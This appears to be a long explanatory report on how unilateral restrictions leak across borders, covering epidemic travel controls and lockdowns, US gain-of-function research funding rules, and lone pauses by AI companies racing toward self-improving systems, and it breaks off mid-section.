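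All this holds early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease. Once immunity slows the open region's outbreak, fewer infected people cross the border, and a region that has stayed locked down can avoid most infections.

### The delay from blocking imported cases

A region that cannot change its neighbour's policy can try to stop infected travellers. Let cases at the source grow at a rate r per day, so that imported cases grow in proportion to e^(rt). If border controls block a share p of them, the remainder is (1 − p)e^(rt). Imports reach any given level later than they would have without controls, and the delay D is the extra time they need to make up for the blocked share:

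**(1 − p) × e^(rD) = 1, so D = ln(1/(1 − p))/r**

With a doubling time of three days, r is ln(2)/3, or about 0.23 per day.

| Share of imported cases blocked | Delay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days |
| 90% | 10 days |
| 99% | 20 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days |

Every tenfold reduction in imported cases gains the same ten days. Going from blocking 90 percent of infected travellers to blocking 99 percent means catching nine out of ten of those the first controls missed, and it gains only another ten days. The same controls gain more time when cases at the source grow more slowly. If cases there double every six days, blocking 90 percent gains twenty days.

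The formula assumes that growth at the source continues and that the controls start before many infected people have arrived. It breaks down when so few infected travellers get through that the timing of the first arrival depends on chance. Australia kept pandemic influenza out for about a year in 1918 by controlling its external border, which is longer than the formula would give for any plausible percentage. Very small numbers of imported cases matter most to places with almost no infections of their own. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* finds that border cases make a significant difference when the government keeps community infections very low, but have little effect on the time spent under strict rules when it tolerates more.

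### Wuhan and other travel restrictions

China closed Wuhan to travel on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Outbreak to pandemic*, estimated the effect by simulating more than 3,200 population centres worldwide, linked by air and ground travel. They put the epidemic's doubling time at 4.2 days.

The Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only 3 to 5 days, mainly because it came late. In the simulation, 7,474 people outside Wuhan were already infected the day before the ban, and the virus kept spreading from them without new arrivals from the city. The import formula does not cover outbreaks that have already started.

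The ban gained more time for other countries, which had received fewer cases. About 86 percent of the cases exported from mainland China had come from Wuhan, and the ban at first reduced exports from the mainland by 77 percent. By the formula, that reduction amounts to a delay of about nine days. In the simulation, exported cases were growing again after two to three weeks, mainly from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen. The ban did not cover these later cases, because the outbreaks in those cities had begun before it.

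The simulation also tests the formula at higher values of p. In the simulation, cutting travel to and from mainland China by 90 percent, with no change in transmission, delays the epidemic there by no more than two weeks. The formula gives 14 days. The match is partly luck, because the restriction applies to international travel, while the delay is to the epidemic inside China.

Exported cases allow a fairer comparison. A 40 percent cut in travel lets through six times as many people as a 90 percent cut. By 1 March, other countries detect 170 imported cases a day under the 40 percent cut and 35 under the 90 percent cut, or about 4.9 times as many. The formula's simplifying assumption that imports fall in proportion to the travel blocked is therefore roughly right.

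Reducing transmission at the source limits imported cases elsewhere more than cutting travel by either 40 or 90 percent. With a 40 percent travel cut and a 25 percent reduction in transmission, other countries detect 26 imported cases a day on 1 March, fewer than with a 90 percent travel cut alone.

Researchers expected little from border closures long before COVID-19. Scalia Tomba and Wallinga treated the weak effect as a given in the title of their 2008 paper, *A simple explanation for the low impact of border control*. The evidence from the pandemic is more mixed. *Impact of international travel and border control measures on the global spread*, a study from early 2020, concluded that the measures probably slowed the export of cases from China but could not contain the virus, because most infected travellers arrived before they had symptoms. In a VoxEU column, the economists Rothert, Brady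 and Insler mention a study in which border closures within Europe's Schengen area reduced the spread in the first weeks. *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a synthesis of systematic reviews, describes the role of such measures as still unclear. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as effective. A ten-day delay, for example, does not keep a disease out, but it gives hospitals time to find more beds.

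### Leaks inside a quarantine

Infections can escape from a restricted area even when one government controls the whole territory. In *Interacting Regional Policies in Containing a Disease*, Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) simulated an outbreak among 140,000 people in 40 locations, where 21 percent of contacts were between people in different locations. The simulated government detected one infection in ten and quarantined everyone within a certain number of contacts of the first case.

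| Conditions | Infections per million people | Days of quarantine per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate detection, full compliance | 277 | 0.8 million |
| Detection three periods late | 2,256 | 2.3 million |
| Late detection, and 5% of people never quarantine | 5,138 | 6.5 million |

When 5 percent of people ignore the quarantine, infections more than double and the total time people spend in quarantine nearly triples. Leakage can therefore make a policy more burdensome as well as less effective.

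Chandrasekhar and colleagues also show why slow early spread can be dangerous. Suppose again that the authorities detect one infection in ten. If each case infects 3.5 others, an outbreak that has spread three steps from its source has caused about 59 further infections, and the chance that all go undetected is 0.2 percent. If each case infects just one other, there are only three further infections, and the chance of missing them all is more than 70 percent. An outbreak can therefore pass undetected through an area where transmission is low and reach one where it is high.

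An infected person may meet people from both sides of a border, so a government that waits for cases within its own territory reacts after the infection has crossed. Chandrasekhar and colleagues find that governments do much better when they also track cases elsewhere and use them to estimate their own undetected infections. Even a few lax governments, which wait for more cases before they act, make outcomes substantially worse for all the others.

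### Displacement and imitation between US states

American states could not close their borders to one another in 2020, and they locked down and reopened at different times. Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021), in *Interdependent program evaluation*, used these differences in timing and movement data from 22 million mobile phones to look for displacement. They compared how travel changed in places that had adopted a policy with how it changed over the same days in places that had not.

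Travel from locked-down counties to counties in other states less than 100 kilometres away rose by 12 percent where the destination had reopened and by 29 percent where it had milder restrictions. Trips to reopened counties further away rose by 4 to 5 percent, while trips to distant counties with milder restrictions fell.

Zhao and colleagues also found a strong effect in the other direction. A state's own closure reduced movement within it by 3 to 4 percent. When all the other states locked down too, movement in that state fell by a further 8 to 14 percent. A state's own reopening increased movement by 2 to 3 percent, while reopening by all the other states increased it by 12 to 21 percent.

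These numbers compare one state's decision with the combined decisions of all the others, so they do not mean that a typical neighbour's closure matters more than a state's own. Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make a more useful comparison in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*. When a third of the states with geographic or social ties to a given state order people to stay at home, movement in that state falls by as much as it would under its own order.

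A lockdown in one state can affect movement in others, because people take cues from friends and relatives elsewhere and have less reason to travel when the office or restaurant they would visit is closed. New York's order affected movement in Florida more than any other state's did, despite the distance between them. Governments also influence each other. Cui, Heal and Kunreuther model social distancing policies as a game in which each state's restrictions make restrictions more attractive to the others. In their model, under certain conditions, once enough states adopt restrictions, the rest follow.

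Displacement and imitation can occur together because they affect different trips. Suppose people from a locked-down county usually make 20 trips a day into an open county next door, whose residents make 1,000 trips a day. If the cross-border trips increase by 29 percent, that adds about six a day. If all the other states lock down and the open county's residents respond by reducing their movement by 8 percent, they make 80 fewer trips a day. Total trips fall by about 74, so leakage measured in trips is strongly negative.

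The two effects are much closer in size when one state acts alone. Zhao and colleagues weight other states' policies by the number of Facebook friendships between counties. If the locked-down neighbour accounts for a tenth of the open county's outside friendships, their model implies that local movement falls by about 0.8 percent, or eight trips, compared with six extra trips across the border. If the neighbour locked down because it had a severe outbreak, those six visitors are more likely to be infected than the eight people who stayed at home, so the relative danger *k* is above 1 and the total risk in the open county may rise.

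The evidence for displacement is less secure than the 12 to 29 percent range suggests. In *The cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Brown reports that Holtz and colleagues, using mostly similar data, found that travel from a county with a stay-at-home order to an adjacent county without one rose by only 0.55 percent. Brown also reports that Georgia had 13 percent more out-of-state visitors when it reopened early. The size of the effect probably depends heavily on the places and policies compared.

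The estimates of imitation have a different weakness, which is that alarming news could lead other states to close businesses and people in a given state to stay at home, without either decision causing the other. Zhao and colleagues control for weather, unemployment, cases and deaths, but they say their data probably cannot establish cause beyond doubt. They also measured movement and deliberately did not extrapolate to infections.

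### What neighbours' policies did to infections and deaths

Studies of infections and deaths also find effects across borders. Italy's partial economic shutdown in March 2020 affected towns with many shops, bars and restaurants more than others. Bongaerts, Mazzola and Wagner (2021), in *Closed for business*, compared death rates across 2,145 municipalities. Closures in a province's business centre reduced deaths in neighbouring towns about as much as those towns' own closures did, probably because fewer people commuted.

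The two governments on the island of Ireland ran separate cycles of lockdown and reopening with an open border between them. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* attributes between 7,186 and 9,611 cases in the Republic's five border counties to weaker control in Northern Ireland. That is 26 to 35 percent of those counties' cases in the first year of the pandemic, but only 3 to 4 percent of all cases in the Republic. Severe re-entry of the virus near a border can therefore be hard to see in national figures.

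Rothert, Brady and Insler simulated what would have happened if the American states with looser rules had each added one of five restrictions, such as closing schools or banning large gatherings. In the simulation, infections in the other states were about 2 percent lower by the end of June 2020 and 5 percent lower by December 2021. These effects are modest, but they come from a small change in policy.

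The effect of extra restrictions also depends on where they apply. In simulations by Wang, Han and colleagues (*Quantifying the spatial spillover effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on pandemic risk*, 2023), stricter measures in only a few states with a lot of internal movement significantly reduced cases nationwide. Location also matters in the two-region example, where reducing transmission is most effective in the region where the epidemic is growing fastest.

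A state that considers only its own interests will usually restrict too little, because part of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Stricter states may then have to add burdensome restrictions to make up for laxer ones. Holtz and colleagues put their estimates into a simple model of these decisions and found that a lack of coordination could lower total welfare by up to 69 percent. This figure refers to welfare as the model defines it, not to infections or deaths. The loss grows with the number of states that do not cooperate.

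### When local closures work better

Regions may not all need to close at the same time. In *Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown on the far side of the COVID-19 epidemic curve*, Karatayev, Anand and Bauch (2020) simulated a year of the epidemic in Ontario, Canada. They compared two rules for closing schools and workplaces after an initial 75-day closure of the whole province. Under the first, the whole province opened or closed together, depending on its total number of confirmed cases. Under the second, each county opened or closed according to its own cases.

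The county rule needed 22 percent fewer person-days of closure and led to about the same number of infections. In small counties with few cases, the disease often died out by chance, and schools and workplaces could stay open until a traveller brought it back. Large cities had infections all year and stayed closed longer. The county rule kept its advantage even when Karatayev and colleagues doubled travel.

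The result is compatible with the two-region example because every county in the Ontario simulation follows the same closure rule. An open county closes as soon as its cases pass a limit, so it cannot export infections for long. In the two-region example, by contrast, the open region keeps its R at 1.5 however many people fall ill.

Regional lockdowns require considerable coordination. In simulations by Karatayev and colleagues, they worked best when counties closed at about 15 confirmed cases per 100,000 people. When the limit varied between counties, infections and days lost to closure both rose, because counties that reopened too soon infected their neighbours, which then had to close again. Unequal testing also increased both. The simulated counties closed without delay, but real local governments may hesitate while cases multiply.

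Local closures were less reliable at the start of the epidemic. They could replace the province's initial 75-day closure only if counties closed after detecting a few cases and tested people with symptoms quickly enough to have at least a 10 percent chance per day of identifying each infected person. Karatayev and colleagues think Ontario, which was short of test kits and slow to get results, probably fell below that rate.

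## Restrictions on gain-of-function research and work moving abroad

A laboratory worker who catches the pathogen under study and infects others can start an epidemic. **Gain-of-function research** raises this concern more than most laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* uses the term for any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, which includes a lot of harmless biology. Policy disputes concern the small part that makes a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat. Scientists do this work to anticipate how viruses may evolve and to prepare vaccines, but critics fear that an accidental escape could cause a pandemic.

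Scientists or the US government have restricted gain-of-function research four times since 2012. Three of the four restrictions applied only to US public money, so some of the work could continue with other funding or move abroad.

### How accident risks add up

Suppose 50 laboratories each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of an accident that starts an epidemic. The chance that all 50 avoid one is 0.999 to the power of 50, or 95.1 percent, so the chance of at least one accident is 4.9 percent. Adding the 50 chances gives 5 percent. The sum is a good approximation as long as each chance is small and an accident in one laboratory does not make accidents in others more likely.

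Partial action therefore works fairly well against this hazard. If 10 of the 50 laboratories close, the total risk falls by a fifth, even if the other 40 change nothing. But real laboratories differ in risk, and closing one with a 2 percent chance of an accident removes as much risk as closing 20 with a 0.1 percent chance each.

Nobody knows how likely this research is to start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), combined past rates of laboratory infection with estimates of how often one infected worker would set off wider spread. They concluded that a year of work on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus in one laboratory might have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who does such work, replied that with his laboratory's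 safeguards he expected less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Working out the percentage by which a restriction changes the accident rate does not require knowing the rate.

### The accident rate after a partial stop

Let A be the world's yearly accident rate and c the share of that risk that comes from covered work. If all covered work stops, the rate falls by cA to (1 − c)A. Outsiders then take up a fraction L of the lost work at relative danger k, which adds cLkA. Dividing the total by A gives:

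**new accident rate as a share of the old = 1 − c + cLk**

Suppose restrictions cover half the risk, outsiders take up 30 percent of the restricted work, and that work is twice as dangerous where they do it. The accident rate falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 2, or 0.8 of the old rate. If the old rate was 1 percent a year, the average wait for an accident rises from 100 years to 125.

If the work becomes four times as dangerous, the rate rises to 1.1 times its old level and the average wait falls to about 91 years. The restriction has then made the world less safe, even though 70 percent of the covered work has stopped altogether.

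The chance of an accident over the next ten years is 9.5 percent without the restriction. With it, the chance falls to 7.7 percent if k is 2 but rises to 10.4 percent if k is 4.

The table gives the new accident rate as a percentage of the old for other values, with c still at 0.5.

| Leakage rate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 60% | 70% |
| 30% | 65% | 80% | 110% |
| 60% | 80% | 110% | 170% |

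Coverage affects the size of the change but not its direction. With a leakage rate of 30 percent, a restriction backfires when k exceeds about 3.3, whether it covers a tenth of the world's risk or nine tenths. Broader coverage can still help by lowering the leakage rate, as it does for carbon.

A temporary stop gains much less time than a permanent one. Suppose covered work stops for three years, k is 2, and everything then returns to normal. The world avoids a fifth of its usual risk in each of the three years, and the average wait lengthens by only about seven months. If new laboratories abroad stay open after the old ones resume work, the accident rate would be 1.3 times the original, and two years at that rate would cancel the gain.

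### What the four restrictions covered

| Restriction | Who took part | What they stopped | What remained outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2012 | 39 influenza researchers in several countries | Work on the transmissibility of H5N1 bird flu in mammals | Other pathogens, scientists who had not signed |
| Funding pause of 2014–2017 | US government | New funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Other pathogens, private money, other governments |
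| Executive order of May 2025 | US government | Federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research | Private money, other governments |
| Policy of July 2026 | US government and the institutions it funds | Federal support for such research, and for all life sciences research in countries of concern | Private money, other governments, most purely computational work |

The 2012 moratorium came closest to covering the whole world, but it applied to a very narrow activity. Two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had produced versions of H5N1 that could spread between mammals through the air. The leaders of both teams signed the moratorium, along with colleagues in other countries. They planned to pause the work for 60 days but extended the pause to about a year. When they ended the moratorium in January 2013, they asked scientists to keep waiting wherever governments had not yet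 settled the rules, including in the United States and in US-funded laboratories abroad. Others could resume, so whether the pause still applied depended on a scientist's country and funder.

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them. If all 21 projects were equally risky, the pause removed only about half of their total risk after those exemptions.

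The executive order of 5 May 2025 treated work abroad more strictly than work at home. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for other such research at least until a new policy was ready. Both measures also applied to collaborations in which no money changed hands. The order may have removed some of the riskiest covered work if foreign laboratories gave up projects for lack of money, but NIH lost its influence over safeguards at any laboratory that found another funder.

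More than 14 months later, the United States Government (2026) issued the new policy, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. The ban covers any project that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, and recreating an extinct one.

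Earlier American rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. Lists permit another kind of displacement, because a scientist can switch to similar research on an unlisted pathogen. The 2026 definition applies to any biological agent, so scientists can no longer avoid the rules by switching pathogens.

The wider definition is also vaguer. Projects that could produce one of the seven outcomes may still receive funding if an independent review board finds that they fall outside the ban. Researchers first classify their own proposals, and the board may audit up to 25 percent of the negative declarations each year. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. How much of the risk the ban covers will depend on how scientists and the board interpret the definition.

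The rules on foreign work cover much more than gain-of-function research. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or by an institution or individual of concern outside the United States. In other countries, research that could threaten public health or security requires an assessment of whether the institution meets American oversight standards. If the assessments are reliable, they should keep federal money away from foreign laboratories with a high k.

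### Whether the 2026 policy is in force

CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* dated the policy's implementation to mid-November 2026, but the policy sets several deadlines. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review board, and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions and list the entities of concern. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees.

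By early December 2026, there was no clear public sign of the board, the list or the guidance. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the policy but mentions no guidance from the agencies. This does not prove that the agencies missed their deadlines, because they may have done some of the work without announcing it, and the policy requires them to publish the list only "as appropriate".

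NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps all the work the agency had flagged under the 2025 order on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Some of that work might pass the board's review, but neither the board nor the guidance exists yet. For now, the delay in implementing the policy therefore stops more federally funded research than the finished policy would.

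### What a funding rule leaves out

The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all research in the seven categories by American organisations would require further legislation, and it has asked a working group to explore the options. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the restrictions, wrote that such research is "henceforth prohibited" (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*), but this overstates the restrictions on private research.

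For now, a university that receives federal life sciences money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research funded from other sources and report it once a year. The policy strongly encourages the university to prevent and stop such projects but does not ban them. An institution without federal money does not have to report. The government encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its future eligibility for federal funds.

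Leakage can therefore happen without anyone emigrating. A scientist who loses a federal grant could continue in the same building with money from a foundation. Relative danger might then be close to 1, or somewhat higher if the new funder demands less oversight. When work moves to several destinations, Lk is calculated for each and added up. If 10 percent of the covered work moves to private funding at home with a k of 1.5, and 20 percent moves abroad with a k of 3, the sum is 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75. If the restrictions cover half the risk, the accident rate falls to about 88 percent of its old level. Stopping only the domestic move would lower it to 80 percent, while stopping only the move abroad would lower it to about 58 percent.

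A February 2025 Senate bill would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research, according to GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress. If the bill applied regardless of who funded the research, a university that hosted even one privately funded project would lose all its federal research grants. A company that doesn't want federal grants could still do the research.

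A separate proposal would limit American private investment abroad. The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes a draft rule of October 2026 that would bar certain investments in foreign developers of prohibited technologies. The prohibited technologies would include some biological work on export-controlled agents and toxins, and on new ones with similar effects. The Treasury was taking comments until 7 December. Even if it adopts the rule, foreign governments and investors could still fund such work.

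Purely computational research also remains eligible for federal money unless it involves an entity of concern. A team can therefore use a federal grant to design a new biological agent on a computer, but not to create it if that would count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The design could then make the laboratory work easier for someone with another funder.

These gaps make coverage hard to estimate. Suppose American laboratories account for half the world's risk, federal money pays for 80 percent of their risky work, and American grants pay for a tenth of the risky work abroad. Coverage is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 percent. With a leakage rate of 30 percent and a k of 2, a complete funding ban would reduce the accident rate by 18 percent. If scientists and reviewers classified a third of the risky projects as permissible, coverage would drop to 30 percent and the reduction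 to 12 percent. These inputs are invented, and nobody has published reliable estimates of the real values.

### The argument that the work will move abroad

James Giordano and Diane DiEuliis warned in the journal *mSphere* in 2025 that if the United States restricts gain-of-function research, other countries may take it up under weaker oversight.

Restrictions in the United States can raise the accident rate only if other governments or private funders want the results enough to pay for them and have trained people and suitable laboratories. These funders must also support more of the work because the United States does less, and the risk they add must exceed the risk removed by stopping the American work. A foreign programme that would have existed anyway belongs to the uncovered remainder.

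Scientists would find it difficult to move this research abroad quickly. The American ban applies to federal grants everywhere, so scientists who leave for Europe cannot take their federal funding for this work with them. Their new employer has to pay for the project and provide a high-containment laboratory, which takes years to build and approve if none exists. These obstacles matter less over a decade. A government that has long wanted its own programme may also see an opportunity to recruit American specialists.

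Leakage could even be negative, because American laboratories publish methods and train foreign researchers, so stopping the work at home could slow it elsewhere. Other governments may also copy the ban. The policy calls for a worldwide end to dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it, and the Department of Health and Human Services has asked international partners to join. Both effects are plausible, but there is no good evidence of their size, and a country that distrusts Washington might expand the research instead.

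How much weaker oversight abroad matters depends on how much work moves. A restriction increases total risk only when k, the risk of the work abroad relative to its risk at home, exceeds 1/L, where L is the share of restricted work that moves. Accident records are too incomplete to show which countries, if any, exceed that threshold. Work could also become safer if it moves from a poorly run American laboratory to a well-run Dutch one.

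A restriction can reduce accidents and still be a mistake if the lost research would have prevented more harm. Many scientists find this separate objection more pressing. The ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP News that the policy's broad categories would hamper the response to outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer recommended investing in safer facilities and better training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar warnings from specialists in infectious disease and biosafety. Safer laboratories would lower the accident rate without giving anyone a reason to move, but some risk would remain wherever the work continued. To limit the loss of useful research, the policy permits the development of essential medical products and countermeasures.

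The Congressional Research Service lists supporting safer alternatives as an option for Congress. An alternative that answered the same scientific question would reduce the loss from a ban. It would also give foreign funders less reason to take over the banned work, which would lower L.

### How little anyone has measured

There is very little direct evidence that restrictions have caused gain-of-function research to move abroad. Individual scientists may have moved or found other funders, but that would not show how much extra work took place elsewhere. No one has established a leakage rate for the 2012 moratorium, the 2014 pause or the 2025 order.

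It is hard to tell whether restrictions on gain-of-function research move work abroad, partly because few projects are involved. The 2014 pause stopped only 21 at first, so a few career decisions made for unrelated reasons could hide an effect of the policy or look like one. Papers often appear years after an experiment, and some governments and companies may not publish their most sensitive work at all. Changes in the definition of gain-of-function research also make it hard to compare periods.

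The best overview of this research is *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, a 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It used machine learning and expert review to identify about 7,000 papers. US institutions contributed more of these than institutions in any other country, but the work is international. An American funding rule therefore covers a large part of the field but leaves capable researchers outside it.

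The value of c cannot be calculated from the map. The map also includes loss-of-function research, in which scientists remove or weaken a pathogen's ability to find out what that ability does, and only some of the papers involve pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Harmless and dangerous experiments count equally. The authors' nationality also does not show who the restrictions cover, since American grants support work abroad and private money supports work in the United States.

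Under the 2026 policy, universities' annual reports on research without federal funding could eventually reveal projects that moved from public to private money within the country. But agencies will treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, so outside researchers may never see the details. There will be no comparable count of projects that moved abroad with foreign funding.

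### Embryonic stem cells as a parallel

Researchers have measured the effects of an earlier American funding limit on human embryonic stem cell research. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. The gain-of-function rules have a similar gap, since in both cases the government withdrew its money without making the research illegal.

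*Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, used citations to trace research that built on earlier discoveries, and compared how it developed in the United States and elsewhere before and after the policy. American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it narrowed later. Scientists at elite American institutions, and Americans who worked with foreign partners, drove the recovery.

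A funding limit can therefore reduce research substantially even when the work remains legal. The recovery suggests that the drop measured after two years may be larger than the lasting one, because scientists needed time to find new money and partners. Those with the best connections were the most successful.

The 35 to 40 percent figure compares American research with foreign research, so it cannot by itself separate a loss at home from a gain abroad, and it is not a leakage rate. Suppose the United States and the rest of the world would each have produced 100 papers without the policy. If American output falls to 64 and foreign output stays at 100, the United States is 36 percent behind and the leakage rate L is 0. If the policy instead cuts American output to 70 and raises foreign output to 110, the United States is still about 36 percent behind, but L is one third.

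Stem cell research also had eager alternative funders. Opponents objected to the destruction of embryos, but many patients, companies and state governments wanted the research to continue. California's voters approved $3 billion for it in 2004. Research that makes a pathogen more dangerous has less commercial appeal and needs specialised containment, which should make federal support harder to replace. Military interest could make that support easier to replace, and published papers might not show this.

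The location of a stem cell experiment also makes little difference to global safety, so the 2001 limits provide no evidence about k. The 2026 policy blocks part of the route by which stem cell research recovered. Scientists must name their foreign collaborators when they apply for federal money, and agencies may not fund research by partners in countries of concern. An American virologist would therefore find it harder than a stem cell biologist did to keep a federal grant while doing the restricted part of a project with a partner abroad.

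## What happens when one AI company pauses

When one of 50 laboratories closes, its share of the accident risk disappears. A pause by one AI company may achieve much less if the danger begins when anyone builds a certain system, such as an AI that can design its own successors without human help. The pause then delays the danger only if that company would have been the first to build the system, and only until the next company builds it.

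### The first-to-arrive rule

Suppose developers A, B, C and D would build the dangerous system in months 24, 26, 28 and 34. If one developer pauses for 12 months, its date is delayed by 12 months and the others' dates don't change.

**time gained = earliest date with the pause − earliest date without it**

| Who pauses for 12 months | A | B | C | D | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | **24** | 26 | 28 | 34 | 0 |
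| A | 36 | **26** | 28 | 34 | 2 months |
| A and B | 36 | 38 | **28** | 34 | 4 months |
| A, B and C | 36 | 38 | 40 | **34** | 10 months |
| All four | **36** | 38 | 40 | 46 | 12 months |
| C and D | **24** | 26 | 40 | 46 | 0 |

A pause can delay the system only until the first company that doesn't pause finishes it. If A and B stopped for five years, C would still build the system in month 28, so a pause of more than four months by A and B alone gains no more time.

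Each developer's contribution depends on who else pauses. C adds six months if A and B are already pausing, which is more than A and B achieve together. If either A or B keeps working, C adds nothing.

The pause can also change when the outsiders finish. If some of A's engineers and customers move to C, C might finish in month 27, and the pause by A and B would gain only three months. If C had relied on copying A's and B's latest methods, it might not finish until month 30, and the pause would gain six months.

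A pause can also change who builds the system first. The relative danger k is then the danger of the new front-runner's system divided by the danger of the one it replaces. If researchers can remove a share s of the danger in the extra time, the pause lowers the risk only if k(1 − s) is below 1. If four extra months reduce the danger by 10 percent, the pause lowers the risk only if C's system, before that reduction, is less than about 11 percent more dangerous than A's would have been.

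### How far apart the leading companies are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

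If a rival passes the leader after seven weeks, the leader could have gained at most about seven weeks by pausing alone, unless the pause also slowed the rival. But the seven-week figure is for leads between models, and a company's model can be overtaken by another of its own. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o1 follows OpenAI's o1-mini. Leads between companies may therefore last longer.

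Score differences are another way to estimate a lead. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 points on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later with 147.1. That difference represents about nine weeks of progress. But the Gemini score's margin of error spans more than four points, or about four months, and overlaps with o3's. The index often can't show which of two close competitors is ahead.

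The leading companies are probably weeks or a few months apart, though nobody outside them knows the gap between their best internal systems. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. Test scores give little information about unreleased models, and developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

### The case against pausing alone

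Anthropic, which says it would like the option to slow down, made the best-known case against a lone pause in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It warned that AI might soon develop its own successors and said that more time to prepare would probably be good, but that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. One company could pause immediately, Anthropic wrote, but this would mainly change who the front-runner is.

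Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to happen, several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, be able to check on each other, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A company that secretly continued could take the lead.

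Fortune (2026) described the essay as urging an industrywide pause, but Anthropic asked only for the option of one. Fortune also pointed out that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company therefore had a financial reason to reject pausing alone. The four-developer example supports Anthropic's claim that a lone pause gains little time. Its claim that a lone pause could also reduce safety depends on how careful the next company is, which Anthropic did not estimate.

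In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This condition follows the logic of the first-to-arrive rule, since a company that pauses alone can delay the danger only by the length of its lead. But when leads last weeks, companies will rarely meet it, and one with a small lead may still be building something dangerous.

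Many employees share the view that companies cannot slow down alone. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause.

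Financial commitments add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years, so a company that pauses may have to keep paying for computing power while its revenue grows more slowly than planned.

### Why competing companies go faster than a common rule would allow

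Competition can make companies go faster than they would choose to as a group. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They begin with a system that automates machine learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, while finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

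Delay gives safety research more time, and in the model a year of that research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay also adds hazard because the world spends longer exposed to existing systems. Let V be the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

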